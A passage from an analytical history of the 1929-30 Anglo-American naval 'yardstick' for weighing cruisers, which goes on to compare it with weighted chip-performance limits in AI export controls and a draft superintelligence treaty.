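10,000 ÷ 15,166 = 0.66

Jones's factor of 0.96 would have given the United States 10,417 tons of six-inch cruisers for each eight-inch cruiser it gave up. The treaty allowed it almost 50 percent more. Age cannot explain the difference, since all the ships would be new.

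The odd figure of 15,166 has a simple origin. If the United States gave up all three ships, its total had to rise to the British 339,000 tons. It would have 150,000 tons of eight-inch cruisers and its basic allotment of 143,500 tons of six-inch ones, leaving:

339,000 − 150,000 − 143,500 = 45,500 tons

The rate came from dividing 45,500 tons by three, which gives 15,166⅔, not from anyone's estimate of what the guns were worth. The drafters dropped the fraction, so an American fleet that used the whole option would total 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's.

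The change since February supports this. Stimson's offer had allowed 42,000 tons for the three ships, or 14,000 tons each, which implies a factor of 0.71. Between February and April, the basic American allotment of six-inch cruisers fell from 147,000 tons to 143,500. The total after the exchange still had to be 339,000 tons, so the 3,500 tons were added to the option, which raised the allowance for each ship by about 1,167 tons even though the guns had not changed.

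Hoover used another comparison while the treaty was before the Senate. He said the choice was between the Board's 30,000 tons of eight-inch cruisers and the treaty's 38,500 tons of six-inch cruisers. He seems to have got the 38,500 figure by subtracting the six-inch cruisers in the Board's September fleet, about 105,000 tons, from the treaty's 143,500. The next table puts these comparisons together.

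| Comparison | Eight-inch tons | Six-inch tons | Implied gun factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange that Jones opposed, January | 30,000 | 35,000 | 0.86 |
| Stimson's offer, February | 30,000 | 42,000 | 0.71 |
| American and British leads under the treaty's ceilings | 33,200 | 48,700 | 0.68 |
| Article 18, all three ships | 30,000 | 45,498 | 0.66 |
| Hoover's comparison with the Board's plan | 30,000 | 38,500 | 0.78 |

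All five are well below Jones's figure. Four fall within the range of 0.46 to 0.82 implied by MacDonald's remarks of the previous summer, though the fleet comparisons also reflect the greater age of many British ships. A low factor had helped Britain in 1929, when it was claiming six-inch tonnage to balance an American lead, but in Article 18 it helped the United States, because that country was now giving up eight-inch ships.

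If the United States took the option for all three ships, its cruiser fleet would be practically the same as Britain's, with 150,000 tons of eight-inch cruisers to Britain's 146,800 and 188,998 tons of six-inch cruisers to Britain's 192,200. Article 18 therefore preserved the American half of February's option to duplicate. The treaty dropped the British half, since it limited Britain to fifteen eight-inch ships and gave it no way to exchange six-inch tonnage for more. Alexander told the House of Commons that Britain would not build the three further eight-inch cruisers in its programmes of 1928 and 1929, according to *First Lord Explains*, a wireless report of 30 April.

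The rate applied only to three American ships, and only in one direction. This limitation became clear when senators asked about Article 21, which let a government exceed its limits if building by an outside power threatened its security. The other two governments could then make a proportionate increase "in the category or categories specified". Adams and Jones thought that if Britain used the clause to build six-inch cruisers, the United States could respond with an equal tonnage of eight-inch ones. Pratt, Train and Captain Smyth of the Bureau of Ordnance thought that the United States would have to build six-inch ships too. A general conversion rate would have allowed a smaller tonnage of eight-inch ships instead, but the treaty had none.

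In his *Statement About the London Naval Conference* of 11 April, Hoover (1930) gave the American cruiser total as 339,000 tons if the United States built the same types as Britain, and 323,000 if it built more of the large ones. He presented both as parity. A year earlier he had told reporters that tonnage did not represent the fighting strength of ships, but he now described every part of the agreed fleets in tons. He also claimed a saving of up to a billion dollars over six years, measured against the fleet that Britain had wanted at Geneva in 1927, which the United States had never agreed to match. By Hoover's later figures, the American cruiser programme would grow from 300,000 tons to 320,000.

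### The Senate hearings

Hoover sent the treaty to the Senate on 1 May, and two committees held hearings at once. The Foreign Relations Committee, which was responsible for treaties and included Reed and Robinson, was generally friendly. The Naval Affairs Committee had no official role, as TIME's *Treaty Talk* noted, but its chairman, Senator Hale, wanted a big navy and held hostile hearings. Price writes that the Foreign Relations Committee grilled the officers who opposed the treaty, while the Naval Affairs Committee criticized those who supported it.

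The abstract Hale presented from the Naval Affairs hearings has headings for the basis of parity and the relative value of the two guns, but none for the yardstick. Senators were still asking the questions the yardstick was meant to answer. Jones, who had written a formula for that purpose less than a year earlier, testified that "parity in actual combatant tonnage is the only practical basis for agreement." This was consistent with what he had told Stimson in February about the formula's limited purpose.

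Pratt was closer to the yardstick's original idea. He told the committee that "fleet combat strength" was a definite quantity that experts could measure with reasonable accuracy, and that the London negotiators had worked from an estimate of it. He wanted to leave out trade routes because nobody could measure their effect on naval strength. Chase replied in his testimony that fighting strength was "not susceptible of exact computation". He thought each nation should get equal tonnage and use it as it liked. The abstract records no formula or figure from Pratt to support his claim, and the treaty's ceilings do not require one.

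Ten officers, including Jones, thought combat strength alone was not enough, and several wanted to take bases and merchant ships into account. Adams answered that this would let Britain bring in its own needs, and that the two countries would then never agree. According to *London Naval Treaty*, a press report of 13 May, Stimson gave the Foreign Relations Committee a similar answer, conceding that merchant ships affected combat strength but saying the treaty could not have included them.

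Nineteen naval witnesses preferred the eight-inch cruiser and four preferred the six-inch. Hughes said that a six-inch cruiser operating alone was "a sort of toy ship". Jones testified that a 10,000-ton ship with six-inch guns was not the equal of one with eight-inch guns, although his formula had put the difference at only 4 per cent. On the other side, Rear Admiral Hepburn said that the United States would be better off if nobody had eight-inch cruisers, and that the only reason to build them was that other navies had them.

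Their figures would have supported almost any gun factor. Rear Admiral William Leahy, the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, testified that a six-inch shell weighed 105 pounds and an eight-inch shell 260, and that the smaller gun fired twice as fast at short range and one and a half times as fast at long range. Multiplying these out gives the weight of shell per gun in a minute:

| Witness and conditions | Six-inch rate of fire relative to eight-inch | Six-inch weight of shell relative to eight-inch |
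|---|---|---|
| Pratt, to the Foreign Relations Committee | 3 | 1.21 |
| Leahy, short range | 2 | 0.81 |
| Leahy, long range | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| Robison, about 12,000 yards | about 1 | about 0.40 |

Rear Admiral Samuel Robison's rates of fire were nearly equal because a crew had to see where one shell landed before correcting the next, and at 12,000 yards shells took so long to land that loading faster did not help. Pratt himself gave the Naval Affairs Committee a ratio of only two to one for six-inch guns in turrets. The treaty's 0.66 lies within this range only by accident. Adams said that "at every different range and condition of visibility the problem changes."

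The Board objected mainly that the treaty took away the country's freedom to choose its own ships. Bristol, who had succeeded Long as chairman, wanted a single allotment of cruiser tonnage equal to Britain's, for each navy to use as it pleased. Reeves said that when the Board agreed to a mix of ships on 11 September, it had not meant to accept two sub-categories. Rear Admiral Moffett, who supported the treaty, also regretted the division but thought there would have been no agreement without it.

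Article 18 did not satisfy these officers. Hughes pointed out that the United States would have less tonnage than Britain if it built all eighteen eight-inch ships. Rear Admiral Day said that if it built fifteen, it would get "ton-for-ton parity in ships we do not need". Pratt thought the option was better than the Board's own proposal because it gave the United States all 339,000 tons without requiring any ship smaller than 10,000 tons. He took this view because he did not consider a large cruiser with six-inch guns a waste of tonnage.

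Reed attacked the Board's experience rather than its figures. Questioning Chase before the Foreign Relations Committee, he established that the admiral had never been aboard one of the new eight-inch cruisers or seen one at target practice. Stimson similarly argued that the United States should not put its "eggs all in one basket" with a ship that nobody had tested in battle, according to the Evening Post's *Mr. Stimson's Defence* (1930).

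Hale opposed the treaty, so his abstract's count of nineteen to four may exaggerate the majority. But Price found that only the same four officers, Pratt, Hepburn, Moffett and Yarnell, supported the treaty across both sets of hearings, while twenty-one opposed it. Rear Admiral Frank Schofield estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of naval officers disagreed with Pratt. Many of them also objected to Japan's larger share. Jones argued in the report *U.S.A Admiral* that 70 per cent amounted to 100 per cent under existing conditions, and he told Hale's committee that the United States lacked bases in the western Pacific.

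### The withheld papers and the vote

The Foreign Relations Committee also asked for the confidential papers of the negotiation, because some senators suspected secret understandings. TIME reported that Stimson refused on Hoover's order, arguing that publication might embarrass foreign governments. Reed had seen the papers and reportedly believed they would help the treaty but stir up "personal animosities and ill-will". Hoover said there was "not one scintilla" of agreement outside the treaty. The papers presumably included some of the previous summer's telegrams about the yardstick. If so, the senators had to judge the cruiser figures without seeing how the two governments had arrived at them.

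The committee recommended the treaty on 23 June. Three of its members, including Hiram Johnson and George Moses, called it "a billion dollar treaty for the purchase of naval inferiority" in a minority report, according to the New Zealand Herald's *London Naval Treaty* (1930). The Senate left for the summer without voting, and Hoover called it back for a special session on 7 July. He told the senators that the only alternative to the treaty was competitive building.

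On 21 July the Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9, on the understanding that no secret files, letters or agreements changed its terms. The American representative repeated this understanding when the governments deposited their ratifications in London on 27 October. He named one exception, the published notes on Article 19, which prevented a navy from replacing an eight-inch cruiser with a six-inch one or the reverse.

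## Explanations for the formula's failure

Historians mostly discuss the yardstick briefly in longer accounts of naval diplomacy, and they explain its failure differently. Fanning emphasises that Hoover and Stimson backed away from a technical argument. Christopher Hall blames obstruction by American naval officers and doubts that the formula was ever more than a way to justify a settlement. Braisted points to the General Board's complaint that the weights were subjective and to the Navy's neglect of Japan.

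### What displacement, guns and age left out

The simplest explanation is that nobody could reduce a cruiser's fighting value to one number. In a telegram that the State Department published, Stimson had justified limiting the formula to displacement, guns and age on the grounds that protection, speed and habitability were "entirely relative to the other factors."

Stimson had a point, because a designer has a fixed weight to distribute, and displacement and guns largely determine how much is left for armour, engines and everything else. But they don't determine how the designer divides what is left. According to Braisted, Van Keuren called the eight-inch cruiser "an artificial type" in London in January 1930 because the General Board had sacrificed protection to speed and heavier guns. Two cruisers of the same displacement, calibre and age could therefore differ greatly in armour, and both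 American formulas would have rated them equal.

Hoover had originally wanted to include speed. In *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930*, Michael Hall (1990) quotes him telling the press that fighting strength was "not merely a matter of tonnage but also of speed and age." Michael Hall and Christopher Hall are different historians. Stimson did not mention range, although it was the General Board's main reason for wanting large cruisers.

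The American formulas also ignored the number of guns. Gunboats compared in an essay entered for the U.S. Naval Institute's 1938 prize contest show why this mattered. The old *Concord* carried six six-inch guns on about 1,710 tons, while the much newer *Erie* class carried four on 2,000 tons. If age is ignored, Jones's formula would rate the *Concord* at about 1,640 equivalent tons and the *Erie* at 1,920, even though the *Concord* had two more guns. The *Erie* was faster and more modern and may well have been the better ship, but the formula would have ranked her higher only because she was heavier.

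A cruiser's value also depended on where the fleets were. At a staff meeting in London on 27 January 1930, Pratt argued that with the American fleet in the West Indies, six-inch cruisers could control the sea routes to South America and in the Caribbean. Jones replied that the British fleet would then head for Halifax. The two men could not both be satisfied with any weight for a six-inch gun while they disagreed about how a campaign would unfold.

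These objections are sound, but governments had already accepted worse measures. The 1922 treaty counted plain tonnage, and Stimson had never expected the yardstick to be exact. Article 18 of the London treaty implied a gun factor of 0.66 that nobody had derived from gunnery. The difficulty of measurement explains why naval experts could not prove that any one weight was right, but not why the statesmen, who were supposed to compromise between the experts' answers, never chose a weight themselves.

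### When strengths do not add up

Both American formulas gave each ship a value, and the governments meant to compare fleets by adding these values together. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester had published a reason to doubt this method in 1914. He considered a battle in which every ship can aim at the enemy and each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. A larger number of ships helps twice, because they fire more shells and also divide the enemy's fire among more targets. Strength therefore rises with the square of the number:

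strength = quality × number²

If two ships of quality 0.5 meet one ship of quality 1, the pair has a strength of 0.5 × 2² = 2, against 1 for the single ship. A yardstick that added up the ships' values would have given the pair 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the single ship.

But this result depends on what "half the quality" means. In Lanchester's model, a ship's quality is its firepower multiplied by the damage it can absorb. If the smaller ship has half the firepower but is equally tough, its quality is 0.5 and a pair is twice as strong as the larger ship. If it has half the firepower and half the toughness, its quality is only 0.25. The pair's strength is then 0.25 × 2² = 1, the same as the larger ship's, so adding the ships' values gives the right answer. A 5,000-ton cruiser would probably be weaker than a 10,000-ton one in both respects, so the square law is a less serious objection than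 it first appears.

Under the law, the right weight for a ship also depends on whether ships fight together or separately. If the large cruiser meets both of these weaker ships together, the model predicts a draw. If it meets them one at a time, it sinks both, keeping √(1 − 0.25), or 87 per cent, of its fighting power after the first fight and √(0.75 − 0.25), or 71 per cent, after the second. British cruisers spread along trade routes would often have met a raider alone, so they would have needed a lower weight on patrol than in a fleet battle. The model is crude, since it treats damage as gradual and ignores gun range, but a yardstick with one fixed weight could not have allowed for this difference.

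Lanchester was probably not the first to find the square law. Writers on naval tactics credit Lieutenant J. V. Chase of the United States Navy with a similar result in 1902. He seems to be the same Chase who, as a rear admiral on the General Board, told the Senate in 1930 that nobody could compute fighting strength exactly. But Price, Braisted and the two Halls report no objection from the Board in 1929 that uses the square law. The law gives good grounds for criticizing the yardstick, but it probably had little to do with the yardstick's failure.

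### Fifteen six-inch guns

Cruisers built after the treaty provide a rough test of the gun factor. The treaty allowed six-inch cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and both Japan and the United States built large ones. Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the American Brooklyn class carried fifteen six-inch guns. An eight-inch cruiser of similar size usually carried nine or ten guns.

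With fifteen guns against ten, each witness's estimate of the six-inch gun's output in the Senate hearings rises by half when applied to whole ships:

| Witness and conditions | Weight of shell per gun, six-inch relative to eight-inch | Weight of shell per ship, fifteen guns against ten |
|---|---|---|
| Pratt | 1.21 | 1.82 |
| Leahy, short range | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Leahy, long range | 0.61 | 0.91 |
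| Robison, about 12,000 yards | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Jones's factor of 0.96 looks more reasonable for these ships than it did for older ones, which carried fewer guns. But the range of estimates is still very wide, and shell weight does not measure accuracy or the thickness of armour a shell could pierce.

After the treaty expired, Japan replaced the Mogamis' fifteen 6.1-inch guns with ten 8-inch guns. The Japanese navy evidently preferred the larger gun when it was free to choose, which counts against treating the two calibres as equal. The United States, however, kept the Brooklyns' 6-inch guns, and Japan's choice does not show how large it thought the 8-inch gun's advantage was.

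The conversion would have caused problems for any yardstick with a low gun factor. Replacing the guns would have increased a ship's equivalent tonnage by 4 per cent at Jones's factor, but by about 52 per cent at the treaty's rate. A navy could have built six-inch cruisers that counted for much less than their actual tonnage, designed them for easy conversion, and replaced the guns when war seemed likely. The treaty's categories had the same weakness once the treaty lapsed.

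The U.S. Naval Institute essay criticises the Brooklyns for a different reason. Four ships of 10,000 tons with fifteen guns each have the same total tonnage and number of guns as five ships of 8,000 tons with twelve. A yardstick based on displacement, age and calibre would have rated the two groups equal, but the essay favours the five ships because they could do more scouting and screening. By its calculation, eleven 8,000-ton ships could have replaced the nine new American cruisers with a loss of only three guns and a saving of 2,000 tons. British officers had made a similar case for numbers over size in 1927.

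### Fitting the weights to the fleets

If no evidence could settle the weights, negotiators could choose whatever weights produced the fleets they wanted. Gibson came close to proposing this on 27 June 1929 when, according to Christopher Hall, he told Craigie that they would not need a yardstick to achieve parity. The two governments could state their minimum requirements and treat them as equal, and the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result thus achieved." Hall concludes that the yardstick was becoming a "mere public relations exercise" for justifying a settlement.

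The fleets under discussion show how easily this could have worked. If age is ignored, rearranging the earlier parity equation gives the gun factor that would have made two fleets equal:

gun factor = American lead in eight-inch tonnage ÷ British lead in six-inch tonnage

The next table applies this to the main proposals of 1929.

| Proposal | American lead in eight-inch tonnage | British lead in six-inch tonnage | Gun factor needed for parity |
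|---|---|---|---|
| MacDonald, 29 July | 30,000 | about 60,000 | about 0.50 |
| United States, mid-August | 80,000 | about 110,000 | 0.73 |
| MacDonald, early September | 30,000 | 33,000 | 0.91 |
| United States, 11 September | 60,000 | 83,500 | 0.72 |

MacDonald's two offers, made about five weeks apart, imply very different gun factors for the same guns. He was bargaining over ships and had no formula, so the factors in the table cannot be taken as his own estimates of what a six-inch gun was worth. They do show that a gun factor could have made each of these pairs of fleets look equal. A discount for age would have given the negotiators a second number to adjust and, because many British ships were older, would also have raised the gun factors in the table.

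Other evidence suggests that the Americans took the formula more seriously than Gibson did. Hall writes that in late August MacDonald changed his plan for replacing old six-inch cruisers. Stimson had understood him to want seven new ships by 1936, but MacDonald now wanted fourteen. Although Britain would still have thirty-five six-inch cruisers and its total tonnage would rise by only 9,000, Stimson threatened to "reconsider the entire situation."

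This reaction makes more sense if Stimson was thinking in equivalent tons. Suppose the seven extra new ships accounted for the additional 9,000 tons and replaced seven ships of 5,000 tons each, and that in 1936 the new ships would be three years old and the old ones eighteen. Under Jones's formula, the old ships would be worth about 21,500 equivalent tons and the new ones about 39,700. The British fleet would gain roughly 18,000 equivalent tons, twice the increase in actual tonnage. Hall has little sympathy for Stimson's indignation, since Stimson had still not produced a complete formula.

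The White House meeting of 11 September supports the same conclusion. The Board had fixed its weights before MacDonald asked for 339,000 tons, and applying them probably reduced the American claim. So the formula did constrain the Navy, but only in six-inch-gun cruisers that the Board did not want.

The record shows that Gibson was willing to make the yardstick fit a settlement and that Jones first suggested it with two particular fleets in mind, but it only suggests that naval officers chose their weights to get the ships they wanted. These historians describe no surviving calculation that works backwards from a desired fleet to Jones's 0.96. The Board also discounted the oldest cruisers more heavily than Jones did, which is hard to explain as bargaining because it would have let Britain keep more of them under a given total.

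### Secrecy and the quarrel with the admirals

Christopher Hall argues that American naval experts took "their revenge for being excluded" from the talks through delay and obstruction. The Board did take two months to write a formula, but it had explained its doubts within ten days, and Jones produced a formula in June. Obstruction by the experts also cannot explain why Stimson then kept Jones's weights from the British.

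The decision to keep the two navies' officers apart may have made things worse. Michael Hall describes frank talks at Geneva in April and May 1929 between Jones and Admiral Kelly of the Royal Navy. Jones told Kelly that he did not believe Britain needed so many cruisers to protect its food supplies, and Kelly assured him that the Admiralty had no plans for war with the United States. Jones then supported a new agreement to freeze navies at their existing levels. They settled no weights, but their talks cast doubt on Dawes's prediction that officers from different navies would fail to agree. Stimson nevertheless turned down MacDonald's plan for two officers to settle the yardstick.

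Fanning argues instead that Hoover and Stimson deliberately backed away from the yardstick because they had begun to hope that a simple agreement on parity might encourage reductions. They also feared that technical discussions would push other countries into separate bilateral talks and confuse the public with constantly changing issues. This would help to explain why they never sent MacDonald the formula, but they cannot have given it up completely, since Hoover was still telling the Board on 11 September that a yardstick was necessary. Perhaps he wanted it for checking American figures but no longer wanted to negotiate over it.

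The British would probably have rejected Jones's weights if they had seen them, because MacDonald assigned small cruisers a far lower value than Jones did. Keeping the weights secret may therefore have only delayed a disagreement, though it may also have prevented a compromise.

Even an agreed formula would not have settled the larger question of total tonnage. On 22 July Stimson wrote that British cruisers in service, under construction and authorized came to 402,800 tons, compared with about 300,000 American tons, and he did not think a yardstick alone could close this gap. On the assumptions about age used earlier, Jones's formula would have valued the American programme at about 263,000 equivalent tons in 1936. The British total could have matched this without scrapping only if British tonnage had counted, on average, at 65 per cent. Jones's formula gave this value to a sixteen-year-old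 six-inch cruiser, but the British total included fifteen new or fairly new eight-inch ships.

A yardstick could establish whether two different fleets were equal, but not how large they should be. Michael Hall summarizes the governments' disagreement over size: "The British wanted parity with security; the Americans wanted parity with economy."

### Japan counted ships

A formula agreed between Britain and the United States would also have had to satisfy Japan. Stimson planned for Japan to prepare its own yardstick, but Christopher Hall suspects that the main purpose was to make the Japanese feel included. He finds that the British and Americans never consulted a Japanese formula.

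Fanning records that General Tanaka's cabinet in Japan, which fell in July 1929, had already approved a ratio of 10:7 for any future naval agreement, and that the new government kept it. Fanning also reports that Matsudaira told MacDonald Japan would accept eighteen heavy cruisers for the United States and fifteen for Britain if Japan received twelve. Those were the numbers in the final treaty. Matsudaira's terms were numbers of ships, so a gun factor would not have altered them.

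A yardstick might even have made the Japanese problem worse if the three governments had agreed on a single limit in equivalent tons and let each navy choose its own mix of cruisers. At Jones's gun factor, ignoring age, the American fleet of 11 September came to about 311,000 equivalent tons. Sixty per cent of this would have allowed Japan eighteen new eight-inch cruisers, three more than Britain had, and 70 per cent would have allowed twenty-one. At the treaty's implied factor of 0.66, Japan could still have built sixteen or nineteen respectively. The governments would have needed a separate limit on the number of eight-inch ships, which they eventually agreed on.

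The square law suggests another reason why Japan's ratio mattered so much. In a battle between ships of equal quality, a fleet 60 per cent as large as its opponent has 36 per cent of the opponent's strength, while one 70 per cent as large has 49 per cent.

The American Navy had given Japan's likely demands little thought, and Braisted adds that Reed and Matsudaira apparently reached their agreement without consulting the naval technical staff. Stimson suspected the British of using Japan's requests to reduce American demands. Britain did have an interest in keeping Japan's number low, but MacDonald had not invented the Japanese claim.

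Japan's position did not rule out a yardstick between Britain and the United States, since the governments could have limited eight-inch ships by number and still used a formula to compare the two larger fleets. Article 18 did something similar for three American ships. But the yardstick would then have had a much smaller role than Hoover intended in April, when he called a new formula the key to reducing armaments.

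### The yardstick as a diplomatic device

The yardstick looks more successful as diplomacy, because it let the two governments announce parity before they had agreed on ships. According to Christopher Hall, Baldwin told Kellogg before the British election that he believed a yardstick could produce an agreement. On 18 July Dawes reported to Stimson that the two countries' different situations would "be resolved by the construction of a yardstick." Six days later, before any British minister had seen any American weights for the formula, MacDonald told the House of Commons that Britain had accepted parity, with "a measure of elasticity" for each country's peacetime needs. Michael Hall, who quotes both statements, treats the announcement as a major step.

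The vagueness helped both sides. MacDonald could concede parity in principle while keeping more cruisers, and Hoover could defend an American fleet with less total tonnage. Each could tell critics at home that a future calculation would make the fleets equal. Braisted writes that the yardstick eventually brought the two countries to new negotiations and agreement.

Jones reportedly called the yardstick "camouflage" as a criticism, but the word also fairly describes what made the idea useful. The only source for the remark is the memory of Stimson, who had been on the other side of the argument. Still, it is consistent with Jones's earlier complaint that the idea was "a mess", and Jones knew how little his own gun factor changed the result.

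Relations were already improving before Gibson's speech, which weakens the case for the yardstick as a diplomatic success. Chamberlain had publicly suggested naval equality with the United States on 28 January 1929. That month Hoover discussed sending a journalist, Edward Price Bell, on an unofficial mission to London, and wanted to know whether Baldwin would meet him in person. A new president and a new prime minister who both wanted an agreement might also have reopened talks without any formula.

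The vagueness also soon caused trouble. Five days after telling the Commons that he accepted parity, MacDonald proposed sixty British cruisers, and Stimson was shocked to find that both fleets would grow. MacDonald had spent weeks waiting for a formula that did not come. The promise of a yardstick helped start the negotiations, but it also allowed each government to misunderstand what the other meant by parity.

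### Telling the explanations apart

Japan's role is the easiest to distinguish, because MacDonald's limit on American eight-inch cruisers barely moved. He proposed eighteen in July and September, the number the treaty eventually allowed, while his figures for six-inch cruisers changed repeatedly over the same period. If he had mainly feared American strength relative to Britain's, the United States should have been able to gain three more eight-inch ships by accepting fewer six-inch ones. He and Alexander had told Gibson that they did not mind an American lead. Japan therefore explains the deadlock over the last three ships better than any disagreement about the value of guns does. It explains less about July, when the British were still asking to see a formula and the Americans would not send one.

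Secrecy is harder to separate from self-interest. The Americans may have hidden their weights because they expected the British to reject them, or because they wanted to avoid another quarrel between naval officers. Either motive would have led to the same telegrams. If historians found an Admiralty formula from that summer, they could at least compare it with Jones's to see how far apart the two navies were. Secrecy probably did real damage if the Admiralty's gun factor was close to 0.9, but if it was close to 0.5, an open exchange might have ended the talks sooner.

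Nor can the evidence separate bargaining from honest professional judgement in Jones's 0.96.

There is better evidence about whether the yardstick was only for show, and it differs from one American to another. Hoover insisted on the formula in a private meeting with his own admirals, where he had no foreign government to impress. Stimson reacted to a change in British building plans that made much more difference in equivalent tons than in actual tons. Both men seem to have taken the calculation seriously. But Gibson, who had announced the idea publicly, told the British two months later that they could reach parity without it.

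## What the episode implies for weighted limits on computing power

A treaty limiting computing power for AI would need a unit for the same reason a cruiser treaty did. Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips that differ greatly in speed, memory and how fast they exchange data. If two countries could each own 100,000 chips, the one with newer chips would have much more computing power.

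Governments and researchers have adopted or proposed three kinds of limit:

- A single-chip threshold restricts every chip above a certain performance.
- A weighted total converts unlike chips into a common unit and adds them up. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.
- A training limit caps the arithmetic operations that go into making one AI model. Negotiators could adjust the cap as better algorithms got more out of each operation.

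The single-chip threshold most resembles the Washington treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for one ship. The weighted total and the adjusted training limit are more like the yardstick, because someone has to decide how much an old chip counts relative to a new one, or an operation this year relative to one last year. These comparisons between chips and cruisers are inferences, as are the others in this report unless a named author makes them.

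### Total processing performance

American export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Manufacturers count this step as two operations, which explains the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. An H100 can perform 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is:

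2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP rating is almost the same for both. TPP therefore resembles Admiral Pratt's case for the six-inch gun. Pratt multiplied the weight of a shell by the number fired per minute, so a faster rate of fire made up for a lighter shell.

The United States has changed its formula before. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), operations on short numbers had inflated the ratings under an older measure. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It also weighted vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, at 0.9 and all others at 0.3. Officials wanted this distinction because they thought vector systems had much more value for national security.

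The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations still defined adjusted peak performance in August 2026. But AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so this measure would leave out most of their computing power.

Other governments also accepted the weights of 0.9 and 0.3 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, so governments can agree on a weight. But these weights determine what members may sell to outsiders, and a high or low value does not reduce any member's own stock of computers. The gun factor, by contrast, would have affected how many cruisers each navy could keep.

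### Chips designed around the rules

The first major American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that reached two thresholds. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) identifies these as thresholds for processing performance and for the speed of a chip's connections to other chips. The connection threshold was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, whose connections ran at 400 gigabytes a second but which kept nearly all the processing performance of the A100 and H100 for AI work.

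The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these criteria a year later with simpler ones that no longer included connection speed. As they stood in February 2025, the controls covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) was high enough. The density threshold prevents manufacturers from escaping the rule by making many small, efficient chips.

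Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. A chip with that density needed a licence if its TPP reached 2,400, and a chip with that TPP needed one if its density reached 3.2. The H20 could therefore hardly have been faster without needing a licence. Nvidia gave it more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) than the H100 because no threshold limited bandwidth.

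Navies after 1922 had likewise built right up to the 10,000-ton limit. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* ranks the H20 against the H200, a later Nvidia chip that it describes as six times more powerful. The H200 has about 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth.

American officials have since added memory bandwidth to the test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, an exporter can ask for case-by-case review of a sale to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials presume they will refuse a license for a chip above either figure. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X only just fits,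 with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The officials probably chose which chips to allow and then set the limits around them, much as Gibson had suggested fitting the yardstick to an agreed pair of fleets.

### Weighted totals in American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, goes beyond single chips. It is meant to stop companies based in China and certain other countries from renting computing power abroad that they could not import. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

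The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold. A data centre could give these customers 400 H100s and 157 B200s and stay just below it. The rule thus weights chips as the yardstick was supposed to weight cruisers, counting an H100 as 0.44 of a B200.

The total includes chips in data centres that share work and data over a network. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to check whether officials might count those sites together, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. So companies are already thinking about how to arrange their chips around the total.

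The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, came closer to a national ceiling by giving most countries a quota of imported AI chips, measured in TPP. The standard quota was about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, never enforced it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Because neither this quota nor the new threshold required agreement from the countries it restricted, they are evidence that officials can write a weighted total into law, but not that rival governments could negotiate one.

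### What the draft agreement counts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to pose a grave risk of human extinction. Their main numerical limits are:

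| What the draft limits | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Operations in a training run | 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Operations in further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Connected or co-located chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

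The limit of 10²⁴ operations is slightly below what developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington treaty, which made navies scrap capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels and for having governments declare what they own.

They call the H100 a "fine and precedented measuring stick." One H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, so the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents is a TPP of 253,184. The limit on chips is meant to support the limits on training. At theoretical peak speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Real training runs more slowly, so an illegal run on so few chips would take longer.

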